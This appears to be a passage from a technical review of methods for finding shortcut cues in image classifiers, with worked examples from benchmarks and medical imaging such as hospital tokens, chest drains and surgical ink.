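The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

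| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only if they saw TCAV scores and knew about the cues, and only when the cues were visible. Among participants who had not been told about the cues, explanations lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, so they doubted the model but did not reject it. Showing influential training images lowered the normal model's rating by just as much.

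### Differences that people cannot see

People may miss a shortcut even if an explanation contains evidence of it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested for such evidence by replacing the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy on that test is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

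The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise. Heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on the first dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the second. Influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89 on the first dataset. A method that extracts concepts from activations scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.74 across both datasets. In the second dataset, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, although people could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

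Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where 1 is perfect. Their own measure gave the same heatmaps 0.51, correctly indicating that they contained no useful information.

This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because it shows that an explanation can contain evidence of an unknown cue. But the classifier needed 70 examples of models with the same shortcut, which an auditor with one medical model and no idea what is wrong with it would not have. Cardozo and colleagues also did not test whether a classifier trained on one cue could detect another.

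### Learning from the model's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that looks for shortcuts in misclassified images. The method needs access to the model's activations and an audit set with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other cues.

For each class, the method takes the images that the model assigns to that class and cuts them into patches. It then factorises the patches' activations into non-negative concepts, as CRAFT does. One concept for "waterbird" might represent open sea and another a bird's bill.

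The next step uses two kinds of mistake. A waterbird that the model calls a landbird still has a waterbird's bill and feet, so the evidence it lacks is more likely to be a watery background. A landbird that the model calls a waterbird probably has a watery background, since it lacks a waterbird's body. For each mistake, the method computes how the activations a would have to change to reduce the error L, and moves them in that direction:

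a′ = a − d∇L,

where d is the size of the step. The model's weights stay the same. The method then checks which concepts have appeared or vanished.

A concept's bias score is the average of the net share of missed waterbirds in which the step adds the concept and the net share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds in which the step removes it. As an invented example, suppose "sea" is active in 1 of 10 missed waterbirds before the step and 8 afterwards, a change of 0.7. In 10 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it goes from 9 to 4, a change of 0.5. Its score is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. If "bill" goes from 6 to 7 in the first group and from 3 to 2 in the second, its score is 0.1. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

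On Waterbirds, background made up an average of more than 80% of the typical patches for flagged concepts. An automatic labelling tool described one landbird concept with words such as "bamboo", and a waterbird concept with "wave" and "sea". Removing the flagged concepts from the activations raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the model was using the flagged concepts.

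The results for blond hair in CelebA were harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but no flagged concept correlated strongly with gender. The patches showed hair length, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over many small features, which is also how Delzer and Bender explained their heatmaps. A blind auditor would see several minor cues and might not realise that they all relate to gender.

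A third dataset contained handwritten digits, with colour as the planted shortcut. Removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set, probably because colour and digit shape were too entangled to separate. The method also flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts in networks trained without a colour bias. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, so some false alarms are likely at the 0.55 threshold.

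The search itself used no cue labels, but the researchers used the known backgrounds to choose the threshold and patch size for Waterbirds, then reused these settings on CelebA. They also did not test whether people unaware of the planted cue would recognise it from the patches, which was the hard part of Adebayo and colleagues' study.

### Why a biased audit set hides the shortcut

Any method that relies on a classifier's mistakes needs images on which the shortcut fails. Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of waterbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. The table shows what an auditor would find in three audit sets of 1,000 waterbirds each.

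| Waterbirds on land (invented numbers) | Mistakes on water | Mistakes on land | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 50 | 19 | 30 | 95.1% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

The classifier is equally faulty in every row. In the first audit set, nearly all the mistakes come from the background. In the last, the classifier looks excellent, and its 20 mistakes have some other cause, such as blurred photographs. Collecting more images from the same source would only add more of these uninformative mistakes.

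Vitry and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with the coloured digits. Their bias score was less reliable when the audit set linked colour and digit in the same way as the training set, because informative mistakes were rarer. They suggest adding images from other sources or deliberately difficult cases. This helps only if the new images break the link, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the link is.

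### Reading a shortcut from the classifier's weights

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues avoid this problem by examining what the classifier has learned instead of where it fails. They first called their method ConceptDrift, then renamed it BEE in the ICLR 2026 version.

BEE adds a linear classifier to a frozen image-text encoder such as CLIP. Each class has one weight vector, which BEE initially sets to the text embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck". During training, the "fire truck" vector moves towards whatever helps to identify fire trucks in the dataset. If most pictures of fire trucks include firefighters, the vector will probably move towards the embedding of "firefighter" too.

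To name the shortcut, BEE needs a list of candidate concepts. A captioning model describes the training images, and a keyword tool extracts words and phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary then remove anything that belongs to the definition of a class. For each remaining concept c and class k, BEE computes

score = w(k) · c − the smallest value of w(j) · c for any class j,

where w(k) is the trained weight vector. Suppose "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.30 with "fire truck", 0.05 with "peafowl" and 0.02 with "lobster". Its score for "fire truck" is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. "Street" might have similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19, giving a score of only 0.03 (invented numbers). BEE sorts the scores and places the cut-off where the curve bends most sharply.

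The score compares each class with the one least similar to the concept, so a concept can score highly for several classes at once. It also uses the final weights, not how far they moved during training, so an association that CLIP already had before training could rank highly. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE doesn't separate these associations from those learned in training.

BEE was applied to ImageNet, where nobody had planted the cues. Three of its findings were tested with generated pictures, 1,000 for each prompt, which were checked by hand.

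| Correct class | Added concept | Correct answers without it | Correct answers with it | Wrong class predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The busier scenes may explain part of the fall in accuracy, since they contain objects other than the animal, but clutter alone would not make the model choose "fire truck" 93.4% of the time when there is no fire truck in the picture. Other ImageNet networks also did worse on the same images. ResNet-50's accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1%, and that of Swin-B, a more recent network, fell to 81.5%. This suggests that the association comes at least partly from ImageNet and not only from CLIP.

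Păduraru and colleagues also tested the case in the last row of the earlier table by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. They then trained a classifier with a penalty for class weights that differed in their similarity to BEE's concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% when the penalty used random concepts. Sagawa and colleagues' training method, which relies on examples from the rare groups, reached only 38.9%. On CelebA, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 9.6% to 10.4%.

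### Shortcuts that have no words

BEE can find a shortcut without examples of failures, but only if a caption mentions the shortcut. A captioning model may well mention firefighters. It is much less likely to mention a small metal token on an X-ray, and it can't describe the invisible traces left by a camera or JPEG compression.

The same limit applies to the method in *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which looks for unexpected associations in image search and needs neither class labels nor failures. It captions every image in a collection, extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and compares how often each one appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. When the researchers searched a collection of faces for "person" with an encoder called AIMv2, the share of images described as "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher in the top results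 than overall. Across the models they tested, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction in a second collection of faces.

Captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose 60% of the top results show smiling faces, compared with 40% of the collection. A captioning model that mentions 70% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of other faces would show a difference of (0.7 − 0.1) × 20 = 12 points, which is smaller than the true difference but has the right sign. This assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates in the top results as elsewhere. If the captions never mention a feature, both rates are zero and the difference disappears.

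Specialised training can extend the vocabulary. *S²COPE* (2026) trains a model to generate concepts and applies it to skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without receiving the names or locations of the patches, but the researchers later used patch labels to decide which concepts to filter out.

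*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model agent that makes and tests its own guesses. The agent generates and edits images, records the audited model's scores and proposes an explanation. It then creates new images that should score high or low if the explanation is right, and starts again if they don't. In one example, the agent first concluded that a model associated teddy bears with educational settings, but results on the new images suggested that the association was with children playing with the bears. The agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds.

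The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependence, and its explanations improved with repeated rounds. They built each model by combining an object detector with a second detector for a condition, such as a beach setting. Every planted cue was therefore something a person could put into words and an image generator could draw. Success on this benchmark is weak evidence that the agent could find a scanner trace.

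An auditor can avoid the vocabulary problem by looking at images directly. *From What to How* (2025) automatically flags parts of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident predictions, and people then inspect the associated concepts. This revealed more than 220 failure cases. Some involved visual shortcuts or text in the picture, and others came from class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. This inspection takes time, and people may still not recognise what they see.

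### Several shortcuts behind one known attribute

Sometimes an auditor knows that a model does worse for one group but not which visual cues are responsible. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this case. Its method needs labels for the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and enough training data to build a roughly balanced set.

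It compares three models with the same architecture. One is the model under audit, for example one that diagnoses fluid around the lungs. The second learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, and the third learns to predict sex. For each X-ray, the method computes a heatmap from each model, divides it into a grid and ranks the squares by importance. Call the three lists of ranks u, w and v. The shortcut alignment is

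ρ = corr(r(u|w), r(v|w)),

where r(u|w) is what remains of u after a linear regression on w. The alignment is high if the audited model and the sex model emphasise the same places beyond what the balanced model would predict. Each square's contribution to ρ gives a map of where the shortcut may be, and a corresponding calculation gives a map of the medical evidence.

Earlier work averaged these maps over the whole dataset, which can blend different shortcuts. Achara and colleagues instead factorise the maps of individual images into recurring patterns, usually eight, which they call shortcut groups. On chest X-rays with a planted link between sex and diagnosis, the shortcut patterns were strongest around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the medical evidence was mainly in the lungs. On celebrity faces, the model misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one group. Of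 the ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and blond men were rare in the training data.

The groups also help an auditor decide which images to inspect. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk of error. The 20% of images ranked highest contained well over 20% of the errors on every dataset.

It is less certain whether the maps show what the model uses. A square can contribute positively because both models gave it less weight than expected, so a bright area on the map isn't always one they weighted heavily. Masking the shortcut areas also had inconsistent effects. On Waterbirds, it mostly preserved accuracy but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, although removing a shortcut should narrow it.

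The table compares the requirements of the main methods. It includes B2T, an earlier method that looks for keywords in the captions of misclassified images.

| Method | Labels | Failures in the audit set | Words for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient trail | Classes | Required | Not required |
| B2T | Classes | Required | Must appear in captions |
| BEE | Classes | Not required | Must appear in captions |
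| SPELUNKA | None | Not required | Must appear in captions |
| Shortcut groups | Classes and the suspected attribute | Only to rank groups by risk | Not required |

An auditor can't rely on any of these methods if the set of X-rays is small and biased and the captions don't mention the cue. Gradient tracing would have no informative mistakes to work from, the caption-based methods would have no word for the cue, and shortcut groups would require the auditor to already suspect an attribute.

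### CounterAnimals and the wrong explanation

Even when an audit set contains many failures, their cause can be hard to identify. CounterAnimals is a collection of animal photographs designed to expose weaknesses in CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as having two parts, one showing animals in their usual surroundings and the other showing them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP was much less accurate on the second part, and the dataset's creators concluded that the model relies partly on backgrounds.

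*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) was an early challenge to the background explanation. It replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures around the animals. A gap in accuracy between the two parts remained, so backgrounds could not be the only cause.

In *Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi then examined individual errors. Their method groups an image's patches by the similarity of their embeddings, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the image's match with the predicted class name falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the resulting heatmap mainly overlapped the background. For the other errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true animals looked alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

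CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easier part and 46.6% in the harder part. Backgrounds caused 6.23% of the errors in the easier part and 7.26% in the harder part, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in those parts. Background-driven errors therefore explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Confusion between similar animals accounted for 60.4% of errors across the dataset. Other differences between the parts also mattered, such as the flamingos' poses.

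Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to separate these factors. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each, then varied scale, viewpoint and other properties. Changing the background alone lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 23.78 points compared with the original images. The drop exceeded 50 points for some classes and was almost zero for others. The next table shows results for one version of CLIP.

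| COVAR images | Accuracy | Errors driven by background | Errors between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| New background and scale | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy but barely changed the share of errors caused by backgrounds. Changing the scale more than doubled that share, and backgrounds then caused more errors than similar classes did. CLIP relies on backgrounds, but the accuracy gap in CounterAnimals is a poor measure of how much.

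The new breakdown is also uncertain, because it uses a heatmap to assign each error to a single cause. If CLIP mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah and the heatmap covers the animal, the error counts as confusion between similar classes, even though open grassland behind the jaguar might have led CLIP to choose "cheetah". Placing the same jaguar on different backgrounds would test whether the background affects the prediction.

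## Equipment, markings and scanner traces in medical images

A chest X-ray often contains a side marker, printed text or a drain, and its sharpness and contrast depend on the machine and software that produced it. Any of these can predict a diagnosis if sicker patients tend to go to a particular hospital, ward or scanner. Researchers found the best-known medical shortcuts by testing models at other hospitals, reviewing the models' mistakes or checking a cue they already suspected. Concept methods mostly came later, and some only recovered a cue that researchers had already found.

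### Hospital identity in pneumonia models

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

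The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai training data and 1.2% in the NIH data. About 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would correctly rank a random pair of one case and one non-case whenever the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case is from the NIH. This happens in 0.915 × 0.799, or about 73%, of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same source, and the rule ranks them correctly half the time on average. Its AUC should therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

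Within each source, where hospital identity can't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To test whether the network was using the difference in pneumonia rates between the sources, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided. With a 5% rate at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the training sources and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network relied on hospital identity, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases.

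A second network, trained to identify the source, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But removing the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

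The problem also existed within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where a network identified whether portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed these easily visible differences only when they went through the images by hand.

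### Chest drains and surgical ink

A radiologist noticed the chest drain shortcut while reviewing a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 released by Zech and trained on the NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays. The radiologist saw that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) the model missed had no drain. He then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

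The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model therefore performed worse on untreated patients than its overall AUC indicated. However, the two groups contained different patients, whose collapsed lungs may also have differed in how easy they were to see. The gap strongly suggests that the model relied on drains, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

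Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether an algorithm could have found the same pattern. They clustered the embeddings of the pneumothorax cases into two to five groups and compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so an auditor shown both groups would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. But the same procedure barely separated the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

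*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) studied the drains again using slice discovery, which searches automatically for groups of images on which a model does badly. It covered the NIH X-rays and CheXpert, another public collection. The paper's description of these groups is puzzling because it reports fewer drains than average in those without pneumothorax and more in those with it, the opposite of what reliance on drains should produce. In a simpler comparison, the model was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was visible, in both datasets and whether or not the patient had the disease, which supports reliance on drains. The researchers suspected drains partly because of earlier work, so this was not a blind discovery.

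*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) directly tested the effect of surgical ink on a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

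| Version of the image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Adding ink more than tripled the false alarms. The lesions were the same, so this is much more direct evidence than the comparison of patients with and without drains. Rane and colleagues inserted their microscope artefact into the training images, whereas this classifier became sensitive to ink during ordinary development. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in its training data, but they did not test this. The classifier did better on cropped images than on the original unmarked ones, so something else around the moles was probably causing false alarms too.

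### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

Early COVID-19 models often learned from one collection of X-rays from patients with the disease and another from patients without it. Any systematic difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design by combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A DenseNet-121 trained on this data lost half its predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

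Collecting both groups from the same region did not solve the problem. A model trained on the Valencian X-rays also did well on new images from the same sources as its training data and badly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same gap, and it persisted when only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, which ruled out some other explanations.

The external test showed that the models were unreliable, but it didn't show which cues they were using. Heatmaps suggested several, including the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the edges of the image.

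The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which indicates that the models used the patient's position.

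Both datasets had differences in position, so a model could use them and still do well at a new hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee conclude that external testing alone can miss a shortcut. Part of the performance that remained in Valencia may have come from a shortcut.

The text annotations that Kauffmann and colleagues found in PubMedCLIP are a related shortcut, which similarity maps exposed without an external test.

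### Dermatologists and generated counterfactuals

Heatmaps work poorly for cues such as colour or skin texture, which can cover the whole image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead generated counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered to change the classifier's decision. They describe this work in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

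The team audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. They used skin-microscope images from the ISIC collection and ordinary clinical photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. For each classifier and collection, they trained a generative model to turn an image into two realistic versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. Training discouraged changes that had no effect on the classifier's output. The team discarded pairs that had visible defects or that the classifier did not label as intended.

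Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs without knowing which image the classifier considered malignant. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed. Because they were not limited to a fixed list of concepts, this is closer to a blind audit than most of the demonstrations with planted cues.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists use this sign too. Other differences had less medical justification. Hair in the microscope images tended to push the classifiers toward a benign prediction, and two classifiers associated more textured skin with benign lesions. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the microscope-image pairs.

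The pink tint was easy to test separately because software can change an image's colour without redrawing the lesion. The researchers recoloured all 20,260 ISIC images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, give more benign predictions, lowering its output by up to 0.17. The same change made Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, give more malignant predictions. Both directions matched the dermatologists' notes, so the study both identified tint as a possible influence and provided evidence that these classifiers rely on it.

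DeGrave and colleagues had no equally reliable way to change most of the other attributes one at a time. How often a difference appeared also doesn't measure its importance, because the frequency depends partly on what the generative model tends to change and what dermatologists tend to notice. If the model changed a faint trace that people cannot see, the dermatologists would not have recorded it. A difference they did record, such as darker background skin, could reflect lighting, camera settings or skin tone.

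### MONET and searches with medical phrases

Having dermatologists describe thousands of images takes a lot of work. MONET, a 2024 model for skin images, automates part of this by scoring each image against a medical phrase that an auditor enters, such as "surgical ink". According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, MONET's developers trained a CLIP-type model on 105,550 image-text pairs from medical papers and textbooks.

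*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, by MONET's developers, proposes using these scores to audit both datasets and models. Suppose the average score for "surgical ink" is 0.31 among benign moles that a classifier flags and 0.22 among those it correctly clears (invented numbers). The auditor would then have reason to suspect that ink contributes to these false positives. The scores could also show that ink is more common on melanomas in the training set, which is the explanation proposed for the European device.

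The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) also describes using MONET to build classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. These classifiers normally need training images with concept labels, and MONET could supply the labels automatically.

MONET scores the images and doesn't examine the classifier's internals. The images the classifier gets wrong could therefore have higher ink scores just because doctors mark the moles that are hardest to diagnose. Repeating the experiment with and without ink would show whether the ink causes the mistakes. The auditor also has to think of a phrase for each concept, and MONET's training text is unlikely to describe the noise of a particular camera.

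### Sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI encoders

SAEs don't require an auditor to choose phrases in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (March 2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical encoder, and the general-purpose DINOv3. The scans came from ten institutions, and the researchers kept all the scans from three of them for testing.

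The latents preserved much of the anatomical information. On anatomical tasks, a classifier using only ten latents recovered 87.8% of the full embeddings' AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. An untrained version of BiomedParse again showed that reconstruction is a poor test of whether latents are meaningful. SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its embeddings, but their AUC on the anatomical tasks was at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the trained encoder's full embeddings.

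MedGemma then named the 100 latents in each SAE that scored highest on a measure of having a single meaning. In a separate test, MedGemma was given a latent's images and had to choose between that latent's name and four names from other latents. It chose correctly for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse latents. Guessing would get about 20 right in each set. The names covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and patient demographics.

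These results are encouraging for audits, but the study did not test for shortcuts. Its scans exclude pathological cases, so no cue in them could serve as a shortcut for a disease. A latent for MRI, for example, would be a concern only if a diagnostic model used it to predict disease because MRI patients are sicker.

The team's selection method would also tend to leave out scanner traces. They calculated a latent's coherence from the organs visible in its ten most activating images. For each pair of images, they divided the number of organs in both by the number in either. If one image shows only the heart and lungs and another shows only the heart and liver, the overlap is 1/3. A latent for one manufacturer's scanner might activate on heads, chests and pelvises, which share few organs. Its coherence would be close to zero, so the team would probably never ask MedGemma to name it.

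### An attention head drawn to corner text

Auditors can also examine the parts of a vision transformer that move information between patches. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every patch a weight that determines how much of its information to pass on. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, a study from October 2026, examined all 144 heads of an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. They measured how widely each head spread its weights a(i) with the entropy

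H = −Σ a(i) log a(i).

One attention head in the encoder's eighth layer had an entropy of 2.88, compared with log 196, or about 5.28, for attention spread evenly over all 196 patches. On an X-ray with text in the top-left corner, this head put 34.6% of its weight on a single corner patch. The maximum for any other head was 12.4%.

The researchers counted the head as corner-focused on an image if its average weight in the top-left corner was more than twice that in the centre. It met this criterion on 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%) and 158 of 200 NIH X-rays (79%). When they replaced the corner with a realistic continuation of the surrounding image, the weight on the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the affected COVID-19 X-rays and hardly changed in the others. The head was therefore responding to something in the corner, most likely the text.

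To test whether a diagnosis depended on the head, they switched it off in a version of the encoder that another developer had trained to classify chest X-rays.

| Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, corner-focused images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner-focused head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

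If the classifier had relied on corner text through these heads, switching them off should have affected the corner-focused images more, but it did not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other heads carry the same information, so the shortcut is real but tests of the model's output can't detect it. That is possible, but a classifier that ignores the text would give the same result. The two additional heads were also chosen for having concentrated attention, which is not the same as responding to text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

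The study also found that further training on 200 X-rays did not remove the behaviour, as 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. The total rose by only two images, and the average ratio of corner to centre weight fell from 35.6 to 29.2, so there is little support for the paper's suggestion that training may strengthen the behaviour. An auditor can conclude that the encoder remains sensitive to corner text after further training, but it is still unknown whether a particular diagnostic tool uses that sensitivity.

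### Traces that people cannot see

Text and drains are visible once someone points them out, but subtler differences seem to matter too. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray identify its source, and they mention image processing and compression as possible causes.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such differences in a dataset by building classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness, and testing whether they can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest. An AUC well away from 0.5 indicates that the shortcut is available. Sharpness and contrast shortcuts appeared in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. An auditor has to choose the kind of shortcut in advance, and the test doesn't show whether a particular model uses it.

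The best evidence on how encoders pick up these traces comes from ordinary photographs. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that photos of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. A trace of the lens therefore helps predict the caption.

They tested this explanation by recompressing ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class, applied it to a chosen share of that class's images, and chose settings at random for the rest. When compression was unrelated to class, probes could barely predict the JPEG settings from the trained network's embeddings. As the link became stronger, the probes got better at predicting both the JPEG settings and the camera's make and aperture. The researchers had not changed the camera attributes, so the network had evidently become more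 sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

When compression settings were strongly linked to class, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on images compressed with the same class-specific settings. A hospital that tests a model only on its own scans could see the same misleading improvement.

Training without labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Stojnić and colleagues found that the DINO encoders were less sensitive than those trained with labels or captions. They suggest that some sensitivity remains because camera traces help to match two crops of the same photograph. In a visible counterpart, encoders studied by Kauffmann and colleagues matched photographs of fish by the people in them. Similarity maps can highlight a person or a line of text, but they can't localize a trace that is spread evenly over the image.

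Even an automatic search of the embeddings might miss these traces. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering can overlook subtle differences in how X-rays were acquired, because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation. Stojnić and colleagues' results partly support this. JPEG settings became harder to detect in the later layers of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but easier in one trained on images whose settings were strongly linked to their labels. Training doesn't always suppress acquisition differences, however. In Zech and colleagues' network, the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings than pneumonia did.

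### Why top-activating images can hide a trace

Suppose an SAE has a latent for the noise pattern of a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals often use these machines for patients too ill to be moved, so the images that activate the latent most will show tubes, monitors and diseased lungs. An auditor would probably name the latent "intensive care". The name fits the images, but nothing in them would suggest that the latent responds to noise.

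A language model could make the same mistake, and preparing the images for it may weaken the evidence. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) found in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* that, for some collections, combining the images into a grid of small pictures gave the best names. Shrinking an X-ray to fit such a grid could remove or alter the fine detail that activated the latent.

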